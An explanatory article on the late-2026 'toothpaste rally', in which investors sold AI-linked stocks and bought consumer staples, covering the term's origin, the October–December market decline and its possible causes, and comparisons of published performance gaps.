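# The "toothpaste rally": the move from AI stocks into consumer staples in late 2026

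## What is the "toothpaste rally", and who named it?

In October 2026 investors began selling shares tied to artificial intelligence and bidding up shares in companies that make or sell food, soap, cigarettes and toothpaste. The move continued into December. By 4 December the shares of these consumer companies had beaten the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by large technology companies, by 24 percentage points. Lichtenberg (2026) cites this figure from the Wall Street Journal in *Wall Street has a new name for its dotcom-bubble-bursting playbook*.

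The name "toothpaste rally" comes from Ben Emons, an investment strategist in California, who used it in a newsletter on 29 November. Lichtenberg's article in the business magazine Fortune, published five days later, brought the name to more readers. Lichtenberg also related the move to the end of the dotcom boom in 2000 and to old warnings from the investor Warren Buffett, who had died that week.

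### Emons's definition

As Lichtenberg paraphrases the definition, market leadership (having the fastest-rising shares) shifts to companies whose products people buy regardless of the economy, and those companies' valuations rise even though their growth is not speeding up.

A share price equals the earnings per share that analysts expect over the next twelve months multiplied by the forward price-to-earnings ratio (forward P/E), which is the multiple of those earnings that investors are willing to pay. Suppose analysts expect a soap maker to earn $2 a share and investors pay 20 times that, or $40. If analysts raise their forecast to $2.40 and the multiple stays at 20, the price rises to $48. If the forecast stays at $2 and the multiple rises to 24, the price also reaches $48. The price rises 20% either way, but only the second case is a toothpaste rally in Emons's sense. In that case, new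 buyers pay more for the same expected profits, and the gain lasts only as long as other investors accept the higher multiple.

A one-day rise in consumer staples stocks is not enough to count as a toothpaste rally, even if AI stocks fall the same day. On 28 July 2026, Coca-Cola rose 5.0% while the memory-chip maker Micron fell 8.9% and the chipmaker AMD fell 8.1%. But Coca-Cola's latest results had beaten expectations, with second-quarter revenue up 7%. *美芯片股暴跌，防御股能否接棒？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 金融界 on that day's trading, attributed part of the rise to those results and only part to investors' wish for safety.

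Mark Hackett, chief market strategist at Nationwide's Investment Management Group, thought October fit the definition better. He saw little sign of a sudden improvement in consumer demand and thought investors were mostly seeking safety. His comments appeared in MarketWatch's *Investors' search for safety has made toothpaste stocks more expensive than tech* (2026).

### Whose phrase is it?

Long before October, toothpaste was a favorite example of something people keep buying in any economy. TheStreet Pro's *new hershey price target as consumer stocks benefit from economic slowdown* had used it that way, along with detergent, by the spring of 2026. MarketWatch put "toothpaste stocks" in its headline on 20 October, nearly six weeks before Emons's note. Emons added the word "rally" and defined the term.

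Emons is an experienced strategist at a small firm. *Ben Emons*, a profile by his former employer Farther, lists jobs at the bond manager PIMCO, at Nuveen and at Medley Global Advisors. In 2020 he founded FedWatch Advisors, which uses language models to turn public statements by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, into investment signals. TrueAdvisor, a directory of financial advisers, lists him at Highline Wealth Partners since September 2025 and shows two advisers at the firm. He also teaches finance and macroeconomics at the University of Southern California, writes for the Odd Lots newsletter and publishes his own newsletter on Substack. An older directory entry, Reletter's *Fed Watch Advisors Notes*, describes his newsletter as free and daily, with commentary on everything from the Fed to crypto.

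Fortune's headline attributes the nickname to Wall Street, but the article traces it to Emons alone. A day later, a short Chinese item, 中财网's *华尔街刮起牙膏反弹 AI狂热退潮防御消费股接棒* (2026), described it as a new term in vogue on Wall Street. This is weak evidence that the term was widely used there, because the item reads like a condensed translation of Fortune's article that doesn't cite its source. It gives the same figures and definition, lists nearly the same companies, and also turns to Buffett. But it dates the start of the selling to October 2025, a year earlier than Fortune does.

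Other journalists covered the same move under other labels. Hackett's term was "defensive rotation". The headline of פדובה (2026) in the Israeli business daily Globes, *מוכרים אנבידיה וקונים קוקה־קולה*, translates as "selling Nvidia and buying Coca-Cola". EconoTimes' *Cramer Points to Four Staples Stocks as Tech Shares Lose Ground* (2026) and *Clorox Leads Cited Consumer-Staples Stocks in November; Philip Morris Falls* (2026) used plain sector language. This suggests that "toothpaste rally" was one strategist's phrase and that one magazine spread it. Traders may well use it in private notes, and a week is a short time for a name to settle.

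The name is also a little misleading about what went up. Of the seven companies Lichtenberg lists as leaders, only Procter & Gamble makes toothpaste. Walmart and Costco are retailers, Altria sells cigarettes, and Tyson Foods, Campbell's and Mondelez sell food.

### The market terms

The other side of the trade is what investors call AI stocks, which are shares whose price depends heavily on spending on artificial intelligence, such as those of chipmakers, cloud companies, data-center builders and AI developers. The table defines the other terms. It also includes XLP, the ticker of the largest exchange-traded fund (a fund whose shares trade on an exchange) that holds the consumer staples companies of the S&P 500.

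| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sector | A group of listed companies in the same broad line of business | Information technology, which includes the chipmakers |
| Index | A number that follows the combined value of a set list of shares | The S&P 500, which covers about 500 large US companies |
| Consumer staples | The sector of companies selling everyday goods that people buy in good times and bad, large grocers included | Colgate-Palmolive, Walmart, Costco |
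| Defensive stocks | Shares of companies whose sales vary little with the economy: consumer staples, health care and utilities | An electricity company, whose customers keep the lights on in a recession |
| Rotation | A shift in which some sectors rise while others fall, as investors change what they prefer to hold | In October staples rose 11.4% and the Nasdaq-100 fell almost 7%, as EconoTimes reported from CNBC |
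| Forward P/E | A share's price divided by the earnings per share that analysts expect over the next twelve months | On 20 October, 23.8 for staples and 19.8 for information technology, according to MarketWatch |
| Return gap | The return of one group of shares minus that of another over the same dates, in percentage points | In November XLP rose 2% and the S&P 500 fell 2.61%, by EconoTimes' figures: a gap of 4.61 points |
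| Correction | A fall of at least 10% from a recent high; a fall of at least 20% is a bear market | An index that peaks at 30,000 and drops to 27,000 |
| Basis point | One hundredth of a percentage point, the usual unit for changes in interest rates | Emons puts the tightening in financial markets since a late-summer speech by the Fed's chair at about 137 basis points, or 1.37 percentage points |

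A return gap can be large even when both groups lose money. If staples fall 2% and chipmakers fall 12%, the gap is 10 points. The gap also depends on which index staples are compared with. Over the same weeks, staples beat the Nasdaq-100 by 24 points and the leading semiconductor index by 36.

Investors as a whole cannot move out of AI stocks, though the word "rotation" suggests they can, because every share one investor sells, another buys. A rotation instead changes the price at which someone agrees to hold those stocks. A broad index may not show these price changes. On the day in July when Micron lost 8.9%, the S&P 500 gained 0.21%.

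### Why toothpaste is safer than chips

Toothpaste is cheap and runs out every few weeks, and people can't put off replacing it for long. According to Mauck (2026) in *Toothpaste, Soda, and Groceries*, shoppers who cut back give up sofas before toothpaste.

A handful of very large companies buy most AI chips. The chips last for years, and the companies order many of them to serve demand they expect later, so orders swing much more than use does. In an invented example, a cloud company owns 100,000 chips and replaces a fifth of them each year. If it also wants 30,000 more for growth, it orders 50,000. If it decides that 100,000 is enough, it orders 20,000, which is 60% less business for the chipmaker, even though the cloud company's customers are using as much computing as before. Economists call this long-known mechanism the accelerator. It hardly affects toothpaste makers, because households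 keep perhaps one spare tube.

Dependence on a few large customers adds to the risk of AI stocks, whereas no single household has much effect on Colgate-Palmolive's sales. On 4 December, shares in chipmakers and the cloud company Oracle fell before the market opened, after the Wall Street Journal reported that sales at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had stalled well short of its target.

Frightened investors will pay more for a company whose earnings forecast should stay roughly right after bad news. A share's price is the earnings forecast multiplied by what investors will pay per dollar of those earnings, known as the multiple. When investors lose confidence in a chipmaker, both numbers fall. If the forecast drops 30% and the multiple drops 20%, the share is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of its old price, a fall of 44%. A soap maker's forecast might slip by only 3% in the same slump. If nervous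 buyers then raise its multiple by 10%, the share ends at 0.97 × 1.10 of its old price, a rise of about 7%, even though its expected earnings have fallen. A toothpaste rally is the same effect on a larger scale, and it doesn't require investors to believe that soap makers have good prospects.

Hackett told MarketWatch that investors in October were worried about the scale of AI spending, the cost of financing it and whether technology earnings could hold up, and that they favored companies with recurring demand, the power to raise prices and fairly stable cash flow. Reliable dividends also make such companies attractive. Some of the usual alternatives no longer looked safe, because government bonds had sold off sharply and silver had fallen by roughly half from its record high.

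Steady sales do not guarantee steady profits, however. Shoppers can switch to a cheaper toothpaste, and manufacturers may be unable to pass on higher costs. Hackett warned of both risks and thought the staples with the highest multiples were the most exposed. TheStreet Pro also cautioned that when consumer stocks do well, the economy may be softening.

### The lipstick index

Lichtenberg compares the toothpaste rally to an older drugstore indicator, the "lipstick index". Leonard Lauder, chairman of the cosmetics company Estée Lauder, coined the term in 2001 after lipstick sales rose 11% in the months following the attacks of 11 September. He thought that women who feel unable to buy a dress buy a lipstick instead, so rising lipstick sales signal hard times. According to Lichtenberg, Lauder had decided by 2011 that nail polish was a better indicator.

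The toothpaste rally tracks what investors pay for companies, whereas the lipstick index tracks what shoppers buy, and Lichtenberg counts this difference as the rally's one advantage. It is at least a practical advantage, since share prices change by the second and sales figures arrive weeks late. But share prices also move with interest rates, fashion and investors' fear of owning other investments, none of which has much to do with household budgets.

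The reasoning also differs. Lauder's index assumes that people buy more lipstick because they are worse off, whereas Emons's definition implies that toothpaste sales stay roughly flat during a toothpaste rally. His phrase is also not strictly an index, because the definition, as Lichtenberg reports it, does not specify how much or for how long valuations must rise before the name applies.

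## What happened to AI stocks from October to December 2026, and why?

The Nasdaq-100 closed at a record 31,224.47 on 6 October 2026. By 2 November it had fallen 10.4%, to 27,989.82, according to MarketWatch's *Nasdaq-100 tumbles into its third correction this year as AI worries mount* (2026). The decline continued into December, with some large rebounds. Investors and journalists have blamed doubts about AI spending, the debt behind that spending, the midterm elections and a leadership crisis at the chipmaker Nvidia. Events in November cannot have started the decline, since it began in early October.

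The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite, which covers nearly all the shares on the Nasdaq exchange, peaked on the same day as the Nasdaq-100 but fell more slowly. The Composite entered a correction on 5 November and the S&P 500 on 20 November. Journalists usually mean the Composite when they refer to "the Nasdaq".

The indexes fell at different speeds because they hold different proportions of technology stocks. If technology shares fall 15% and all other shares rise 2%, an index with 60% in technology loses 8.2%. An index with 35% in technology loses about 4%, even though most of the companies in it may have gained.

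### October

For the first few weeks, the selling stayed largely within technology. On 22 October the Composite fell 2.6%, to 26,008.86, and the S&P 500 fell 1.2%, to 7,663.43, its worst day since July, although most US stocks rose. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report, gives the closing figures and attributes the swings in AI stocks to worry that high interest rates threatened the boom.

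Intel and Amazon then reported disappointing results in the last week of October. On 30 October the research firm Morningstar wrote that underwhelming results had added to investors' worries about AI spending. Intel's shares fell another 8.8% on 2 November, to 57.4% below their record close on 22 June. Their slide had begun more than three months before the Nasdaq-100 peaked, so Intel's troubles were partly specific to the company.

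The Nasdaq-100 entered its third correction of the year on 2 November. It was still up 10.9% for the year, and the S&P 500 lost only 0.5% that day. Ryan Detrick, chief market strategist at Carson Group, told MarketWatch that, as in the month before, most of the S&P 500's 11 sectors rose while technology pulled the index down.

### The midterm elections

On 3 November Democrats won both chambers of Congress and several governors' races. Voters also passed most of the 41 ballot measures on slowing data center construction, according to *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026).

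Stocks rose at first. On 4 November the S&P 500 rose 1.6%, to 7,688.62, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, rose 3%, its best day after a midterm election in 44 years. Oil prices had dropped more than 8%, and investors seemed to hope that a divided government would make policy steadier.

Shares in companies that supply data centers fell sharply on the same day. The electricity producer Vistra lost 14%, and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, lost 13%. Nvidia lost 3%. Some of the largest technology companies, which pay for the data centers, gained. One would expect this pattern if investors thought the elections would slow construction. When a state delays a data center, the supplier loses an order, while the company paying for it keeps its cash for longer. This split is better evidence that the elections mattered than the much larger fall a day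 later, when nearly all AI-related stocks dropped together.

On 5 November the S&P 500 fell 4.4% to 7,353.73, its steepest one-day fall since April 2025. The Composite fell 5.5% to 24,315, and the leading semiconductor index lost 11.5%. EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026) reports these closes and the campaign positions that worried investors. The campaign of Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, had called for a pause in data-center approvals until lawmakers adopted protections. Amy Acton's campaign in Ohio had backed a conditional moratorium.

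Few investors expected such politicians to stop construction. Melissa Brown of the investment-software company SimCorp told Reuters that a halt was unlikely, but that any slowdown would be a concern because the growth story for AI depended on building quickly (Almazora, 2026, *Nasdaq enters correction as AI stocks sink after midterm elections*). Jay Hatfield, chief executive of Infrastructure Capital Advisors, called the day a true panic and attributed it entirely to chip stocks and a possible slowdown in the AI trade.

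The timing does not fit this explanation neatly, because investors already knew the main results on 4 November, when the S&P 500 rose, and no new restriction took effect on the 5th. But between the two sessions, South Korea's main index, which is heavy with chipmakers, closed down 5.3%, Qualcomm's smartphone-chip sales missed analysts' estimates, and oil prices rebounded. EconoTimes noted that press coverage had not established that the election was the sole cause.

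The losses also didn't last. On the morning of 6 November AMD was up 13%, after falling 13.5% the day before. The S&P 500 closed at 7,561.67 on 13 November, having regained about 62% of the points it lost on the 5th. That was almost exactly its Election Day close, although the governors-elect and the ballot measures remained. Either investors overreacted on 5 November or better news elsewhere made up for the political risk.

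### Nvidia and Jensen Huang

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's cofounder and chief executive, resigned on 12 November. *Nvidia's comeback bet* (Condon, 2026) reports that this followed an acknowledged affair with a woman suspected of being a Chinese spy. The S&P 500 fell that day and on each of the next six trading days, its longest losing streak since the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

Two events the following week might have restored confidence. Nvidia reported results that beat expectations, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sold shares to the public for the first time. According to *Stocks Skid Into a Correction, as A.I. Worries Intensify* (Rennison, 2026), some investors had billed the week as a referendum on AI investment. Nvidia's shares did not recover after its results. Anthropic's rose 17% on their first day, 19 November, but the S&P 500 fell 2% that day, to 7,175.83, and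 more than 90% of its stocks fell. AP's closing figures for the day, in ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026), show a much broader decline than those for 22 October, when most stocks rose.

On 20 November the S&P 500 fell another 3.7% to 6,910.39, more than 10% below its 6 October record. This was its first correction since March 2025, as AP reported in NPR's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.3%, to below its level at the start of the year. Nvidia fell 14%, its ninth decline in ten trading days, and the Nasdaq-100 briefly entered a bear market, more than 20% below its record, according to Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026). Analysts at BNP Paribas saw "panic selling", according to Lichtenberg's *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'* (2026).

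Nvidia's board had refused Huang's offer to return. President Trump said he had lobbied the board over the weekend to change its mind, and on Monday 23 November it gave Huang his job back. Nvidia's shares rose 31.5%, the S&P 500 4.7% and the Composite 6.5%.

Such a jump leaves little doubt that Huang's position mattered to investors. Nvidia is so large that its shares account for part of the rise in the S&P 500, but probably not most of it. If Nvidia made up 6% of the index (an invented weight), its 31.5% gain would add 1.9 percentage points, and the other 2.8 points would have to come from other companies.

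Nvidia's leadership mattered to other companies because many of them depend on its money. Under Huang, Nvidia had invested in AI companies and agreed to buy services from its chip customers. During his absence, the interim chief executive signaled a willingness to reconsider some of this financing, according to *A selloff, a POTUS, or a recession* (Chittum, 2026). Kathleen Brooks, an analyst at the broker XTB, read Huang's return as a sign that the financing and the rapid building would continue.

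Chittum also asked whether Huang's exit caused the November decline or whether an already unstable market gave his supporters an argument for bringing him back. The dates partly support both explanations. The first reports of an alleged Chinese spy plot around Huang appeared in late October, about three weeks after the indexes peaked. Meghan McCarty Carino, who covers technology for the radio program Marketplace, said in its *Jensen Huang is back as Nvidia chief* (2026) that Nvidia had already dropped about 20% before the scandal and that his return had resolved none of investors' earlier questions about the AI economy.

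Estimates of how far the scandal drove down Nvidia's shares differ because they start on different days. Marketplace reported a fall of 40% between the first reports and 20 November, while Condon reported a fall of a third since 9 November. The shares rebounded by 31.5% on 23 November, which after a 40% fall would still leave them 21% below their starting price.

AI stocks fell again on the next two days. On 25 November the S&P 500 fell as much as 3.2% before closing down 0.3% at 7,182.78 (AP figures in ABC News, *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026*, 2026). It rose 1.6% on 27 November, a shortened session after Thanksgiving, and gained 5.6% for the week, its best since April 2025 (Associated Press, *Stocks jump to close out erratic week*, 2026). Even so, the S&P 500 and the Composite were on course for their worst November since 2008 (Reuters, *Wall Street ends higher as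 battered AI stocks gain in volatile week*, 2026).

### OpenAI's sales and the close on 4 December

Late on 3 December the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's sales had stalled. The company ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, meaning it would take in that much over a year at its current pace of roughly $4.2 billion a month. This was nearly 20% below its internal target for the fourth quarter, which implies the target was about $62 billion.

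OpenAI's sales were also roughly the same as two months earlier, after a muted response to its latest model, GPT-6.2, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Investors were counting on fast growth, so two flat months may have been worse news than the missed target, since a company can miss an ambitious target and still be growing quickly.

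The clearest reaction was in Tokyo, where shares in SoftBank Group, an early investor in OpenAI, swung from a gain of 15% to a loss of 7% within a single session, according to the Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Trading there ended hours before the US government published a weak jobs report on Friday morning, so the report cannot explain the swing.

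The fall in New York is harder to attribute. On 4 December the Composite lost 2.37%, to 24,186.78, and the S&P 500 lost 1.47%, to 7,297.07. Technology shares in the S&P 500 fell more than 3.8%, and Oracle fell to its lowest price in over three years. AMD lost 8.0% and Broadcom 7.8%, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026).

Nvidia also lost 7.8%. OpenAI's sales may explain much of the day's decline in AI stocks, but Nvidia's fall has at least two other possible causes. The news site Semafor reported that the company would probably miss that day's deadline for filing its quarterly report with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. Senators had also questioned Huang the day before about the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China.

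Stocks outside technology held up much better on 4 December. With an hour of trading left, more S&P 500 stocks had risen than fallen, the Associated Press reported. In that respect, the day was more like October than 19 November, when selling was broad.

The table lists the main closes. The figures for 13 and 20 November are calculated from the weekly changes AP reported. The S&P 500's record of about 7,817 is calculated from AP's report that the index was 8.2% below its record on 19 November.

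| Close | S&P 500 | S&P 500 below its record | Nasdaq Composite | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October | 7,663 | 2% | 26,009 | AI stocks fell while most others rose |
| 4 November | 7,689 | 2% | 25,737 | Rally after the elections |
| 5 November | 7,354 | 6% | 24,315 | Sell-off in chip and data-center stocks |
| 13 November | 7,562 | 3% | 25,136 | Huang had resigned the day before |
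| 19 November | 7,176 | 8% | 23,879 | Anthropic's first day of trading |
| 20 November | 6,910 | 12% | 22,618 | Seventh straight loss for the S&P 500 |
| 27 November | 7,297 | 7% | 24,130 | Best week since April 2025 |
| 4 December | 7,297 | 7% | 24,187 | Report on OpenAI's sales |

On 4 December the S&P 500 was no longer 10% below its record. It was still up 6.6% for the year, and the Composite was up 4.1%.

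### How much came before the elections?

The Nasdaq-100 entered a correction, meaning a fall of at least 10% from its record, the day before the elections. At its lowest, on 20 November, it was a little more than 20% below the record. About half of the decline therefore came before both the elections and Huang's resignation, so neither can have started it.

The S&P 500, by contrast, was only about 3% below its October record on both Election Day and 13 November. It then lost 8.6% in a week, which accounted for nearly three-quarters of its decline from the record to the close on 20 November. During that week, Nvidia's board turned Huang down and the company's strong results failed to lift its shares.

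The case for blaming Nvidia's crisis is therefore good but not conclusive for the S&P 500's correction, and weak for the Nasdaq-100's. CBS News, as summarized by Inquisitr, linked the losses of 20 November to a possible slowdown in data-center construction and to tighter federal restrictions on chip exports. The quick rebound when Huang returned suggests that the crisis caused a large part of that week's fall, but the S&P 500 recovered only about half of the week's loss that day.

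The elections are a weaker explanation for the fall in AI stocks. They probably explain the drop in suppliers' shares on 4 November and some of the next day's plunge. A lasting effect on the S&P 500 is hard to find, although fear of limits on construction may have made investors quicker to sell at the next bad news.

### Doubts about the return on AI spending

The remaining explanation, doubt about AI spending, is older than the others. Steve Sosnick, chief strategist at Interactive Brokers, told MarketWatch on 2 November that people were questioning their assumptions about AI. He said that for several years investors had mostly assumed any spending on AI was worthwhile. Rennison also reports that investors first worried about whether profits would justify the spending, and later also about the elections, supply chain shortages and Nvidia's leadership.

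This explanation fits the dates best, since the doubts were present in October and outlasted Huang's return. The doubts also help to explain why Nvidia's strong results did so little for AI stocks in November. Record chip sales showed that Nvidia's customers were still spending on data centers, but investors wanted to know whether those data centers would earn the money back. Investors could judge that better by looking at what AI developers and cloud companies earn from their own customers.

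OpenAI's figures are more directly relevant. If sales were flat from the end of September to the end of November, they stalled just as the sell-off was starting. Investors who sold in October could hardly have been reacting to these figures, which only became public on 3 December, but the figures suggest that some of their doubts were reasonable. However, they cover only one company. Some of OpenAI's customers may have moved to a competitor, in which case demand for AI as a whole could have kept growing.

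These doubts alone cannot explain why prices turned in October, because people had been comparing AI with the dotcom bubble for more than a year while AI stocks rose to records. The weak results from Intel and Amazon came more than three weeks after the peak, so they may have deepened the decline but could not have started it. On 22 October, AP pointed to high interest rates, which make distant profits worth less today and new data centers more expensive to finance.

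Sosnick said the selling was hard to stop once it began because many investors already held as much technology stock as they wanted and had little cash left to buy when prices dipped. With few buyers waiting, good news could not lift the shares much. Keith Lerner of Truist called this a "buyers' strike" on 5 November. In a market like that, a modest disappointment can cause a large fall, which may be why so many different events look like causes.

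By 20 November, some strategists thought investors had changed their minds about AI spending for good. Richard Saperstein, chief investment officer at Treasury Partners, called the decline a repricing and attributed it to slower data-center construction, scarcer funding and slower growth in technology earnings. Michael Antonelli of the investment bank Baird thought the market was giving up the idea that AI companies could spend without limit, though he did not expect this to end the bull market in stocks. Inquisitr reported both opinions, which the men gave during the rout, when it was hard to tell a permanent change from a temporary panic.

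### Borrowing and circular financing

Doubts about returns are more dangerous when the spending relies on borrowed money. Sosnick said one of the bigger questions for investors was whether the borrowing for data centers would be adequately repaid.

An invented example shows why. A company borrows $10 billion at 6% to build a data center that will last five years. In the first year it owes $2 billion of principal and $600 million of interest, or $2.6 billion. If the data center brings in $3 billion after running costs, the company has $400 million to spare. If it brings in 20% less, or $2.4 billion, the company is $200 million short and must find the money elsewhere or default. A company that had paid for the same building in cash would earn less than it hoped, but it would have no lender to repay. A higher interest rate also reduces the surplus. At 8%, the first year's payments rise to $2.8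 billion, which leaves only $200 million to spare even if the data center brings in the full $3 billion.

The companies that depend most on outside money generally fell furthest, as would be expected if this worry was driving prices. In afternoon trading on 5 November, the "neoclouds", smaller companies such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Iren that rent out AI chips, lost between 13% and 17%, and Oracle lost 8%, according to Almazora. Meta lost 3.8%, Amazon 1.7% and Alphabet, Google's parent company, 1%. These three can draw on large profits from other businesses.

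The same figures would also fit the election explanation, because a neocloud that cannot open new data centers has little else to sell. The losses on 4 December help more in telling the two explanations apart, since no new limit on construction was in the news that day. Oracle fell, and CoreWeave was down 12% an hour before the close. This suggests that investors were worried about financing, although chipmakers that do not depend on lenders in the same way also lost about 8%.

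Some of the money comes from Nvidia itself, through what investors call circular financing. Nvidia sells chips to a young AI company and agrees to buy computing capacity or other services from it in return, which helps the customer pay for the chips. As long as demand from outside users keeps growing, both companies benefit, because the customer gets its chips sooner and Nvidia sells more of them. But Nvidia's sales then partly reflect its own spending, so they are a less reliable measure of demand for AI in the rest of the economy.

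Suppose a neocloud buys $1 billion of chips and Nvidia promises to rent $300 million of the resulting capacity. Nvidia reports the full $1 billion as a sale. It may never have to rent the capacity if outside customers take it. Otherwise, Nvidia has to pay for computers it cannot use and loses the neocloud's next order. The same shortfall in demand also hurts the neocloud and its lenders.

This arrangement makes the rally of 23 November harder to read as good news. Huang's return made it more likely that Nvidia would keep supporting its customers, which was a reason to buy their shares that week. But it did not show that those customers could manage without the support, and many of them, including Anthropic, do not yet make a profit, as Condon points out. Nvidia acknowledged the risk in a recent report, warning that it might have no use for "all the capacity we are committed to purchase."

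## How large was the move into consumer staples, and which companies gained?

XLP, the largest fund of S&P 500 staples companies, gained about 13% in October and November 2026, most of it in October. Over the same months, the S&P 500 lost about 3.5% and the Nasdaq-100 about 11%. Published measures of the gap range from under 5 to 36 percentage points because they compare different groups of shares over different periods.

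### The published measures

The two Wall Street Journal figures that Lichtenberg cites, which are based on FactSet data, cover October to early December. Morgan Stanley's derivatives desk compared a wider set of defensive stocks with the Nasdaq-100 up to mid-November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Morgan Stanley flags the biggest defensive rotation in U.S. equities* (2026). The broker BTIG put staples 33% ahead of technology over 30 days. Monthly returns are available for XLP, starting with October's in EconoTimes' *Consumer Staples Fund Beat the S&P 500 by 11.88 Percentage Points* (2026). MarketWatch covered only the first 20 days of October.

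| Groups compared | Dates | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staples and the leading semiconductor index | October to early December | Staples ahead by 36 points | Lichtenberg, from the Wall Street Journal |
| Staples and the Nasdaq-100 | October to early December | Staples ahead by 24 points | Lichtenberg, from the Wall Street Journal |
| Average of staples, health care and utilities, and the Nasdaq-100 | 1 October to mid-November | +13% and −13%, a gap of 26 points | 24/7 Wall St., from Morgan Stanley |
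| Staples and technology | 30 days | Staples ahead by 33% | BTIG |
| Staples and information technology, both within the S&P 500 | 1 to 20 October | Nearly +9% and −3.8%, a gap of almost 13 points | MarketWatch, from FactSet |
| XLP and the S&P 500 | October | +10.94% and −0.94%, a gap of 11.88 points | EconoTimes |
| XLP and the S&P 500 | November | +2% and −2.61%, a gap of 4.61 points | EconoTimes |

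Much of the difference comes from what staples are compared with. Comparing them with chipmakers gives the widest gap, because chipmakers fell furthest. The S&P 500 gives the narrowest, because it also holds banks, drug companies, oil producers and the staples companies themselves. The Nasdaq-100 is in between. It also includes a few staples companies, such as Costco, so a small part of the rally counts on both sides of that comparison.

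Morgan Stanley's figure averages the returns of consumer staples and two other sectors. One of those, utilities, includes electricity producers that had become partly a bet on AI, such as Vistra, whose shares plunged after the midterm elections.

The size of the move also depends on the starting date. Measuring from the beginning of October, when technology shares were close to their record, makes their fall look as large as possible. The British investment platform AJ Bell used a longer period and a global index, the S&P Global 1200. It found that technology rose 28.4% in the first half of 2026 and then fell more than 11% between July and early November, according to EconoTimes' *Health Care, Consumer Staples Outpace Tech in Second Half So Far* (2026). Someone who had held technology since January was therefore still up roughly 14% (1.284 × 0.89 = 1.14). Energy, not staples, was the best-performing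 sector in AJ Bell's review of the second half to that point.

### What a gap of 26 points is worth

Morgan Stanley's three defensive sectors rose 13% between 1 October and mid-November, while the Nasdaq-100 fell 13%, a gap of 26 percentage points. An investor who put $100 into each on 1 October would have had $113 in the defensive sectors and $87 in the Nasdaq-100. If the defensive stocks then did not move, the Nasdaq-100 would have to rise about 30% for the two holdings to be equal again.

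Both numbers are correct, and writers often switch between them without saying so. BTIG's 33% may be a ratio of this second kind. If so, it could come from holdings worth $113 and $85, which are only 28 points apart, and BTIG's result would be close to Morgan Stanley's.

Morgan Stanley called its gap the widest in 25 years, but its figure may be slightly too high. The Nasdaq-100 fell about 11% between the end of September and 27 November in the monthly figures, and the Nasdaq Composite, which moves closely with it, was lower on 27 November than in mid-November. A 13% fall by mid-November fits better if counted from the record on 6 October. Measured from 1 October, the gap was probably a few points smaller, though still very large for six or seven weeks.

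### How much was staples rising, and how much was technology falling?

The gap between staples and technology returns can come from staples rising, technology falling, or both. A gap of 20 percentage points could mean that investors became keen to buy staples and pushed them up 20% while technology was flat, or that technology fell 20% and holders of staples, which were flat, only avoided a loss. The next table splits the gap for each period, using the sector's return in the first row and XLP's in the others.

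| Period | Staples | Compared with | Gap | Part of the gap due to staples rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 October | Nearly +9% | Technology sector, −3.8% | Almost 13 points | About 70% |
| All of October | +10.9% | Nasdaq-100, almost −7% | About 18 points | About 60% |
| November | +2% | Nasdaq-100, −4.65% | Under 7 points | About 30% |
| Both months | About +13% | Nasdaq-100, about −11% | 24 to 25 points | Just over half |

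The figure for the Nasdaq-100's loss in November comes from the investment bank TD Securities, as reported in *U.S. ETF inflows hit $202B for second straight month* (Randall, 2026). The bank's data probably stop on 27 November, one trading day before the month ended, because they put the S&P 500's loss at 3.1% rather than 2.61%. The difference is too small to change the pattern.

In the first three weeks of October, technology fell only modestly, and most of the gap between it and staples came from investors bidding up food and soap companies. XLP's own gain also made up more than nine-tenths of its October lead over the S&P 500. The gap kept growing in November, but mainly because AI stocks fell. XLP's 2% gain that month was respectable in a bad market, but it hardly showed a rush into staples. October therefore fits Emons's definition of a toothpaste rally much better than November does,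 though he didn't name the move until a month after its strongest part.

Over the two months combined, the split is close to even, and the total of 24 to 25 points agrees with the Wall Street Journal's 24. But if staples were still up about 13% in early December, their 36-point gap with chipmakers means chip stocks had fallen about 23%, which accounts for nearly two-thirds of that gap.

On some days, consumer staples and technology stocks moved in opposite directions. Staples gained 1.4% on 13 November while technology lost 2.0%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks are mixed as Technology lags and Consumer Staples leads* (2026). On the morning of 30 November, as AI stocks recovered, staples were down 1.3% and technology was up 0.9%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks are higher; Technology leads while Consumer Staples lags* (2026). These moves suggest that many investors were trading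 staples as the opposite of a bet on AI, rather than on the companies' own prospects.

### Winners and losers among staples companies

Lichtenberg names Walmart, Costco, Tyson Foods, Altria, Campbell's, Mondelez and Procter & Gamble as the leaders. Walmart and Costco compete on price and can gain customers when households feel poor, while Mondelez and Campbell's sell branded food that those households might replace with store brands. Walmart's US comparable-store sales had recently risen 3%, on more transactions, according to Mauck, so some of the leaders had decent business results as well as demand from nervous investors.

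The October rally was also broad. At the start of the month, fewer than 10% of staples stocks traded above their 50-day moving average (their average closing price over the past 50 trading days). A little over two weeks later, more than two-thirds did, according to figures from the research firm SentimenTrader reported by MarketWatch. Walmart and Costco are so large that they could have lifted the sector's index by themselves, but they could not have caused this increase alone because the measure counts every company equally.

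Staples companies' stock returns varied widely in November. Clorox gained 25.92% and Philip Morris lost 12.25%, the best and worst results among the stocks that EconoTimes cited. Target and Tyson also rose, while the grain trader Archer-Daniels-Midland and the energy-drink maker Monster Beverage fell. A general wish for safety can't explain a 38-point gap between two staples companies in one month. EconoTimes suggested that the results reflected differences in business strength, profit margins and how much value shoppers thought they were getting.

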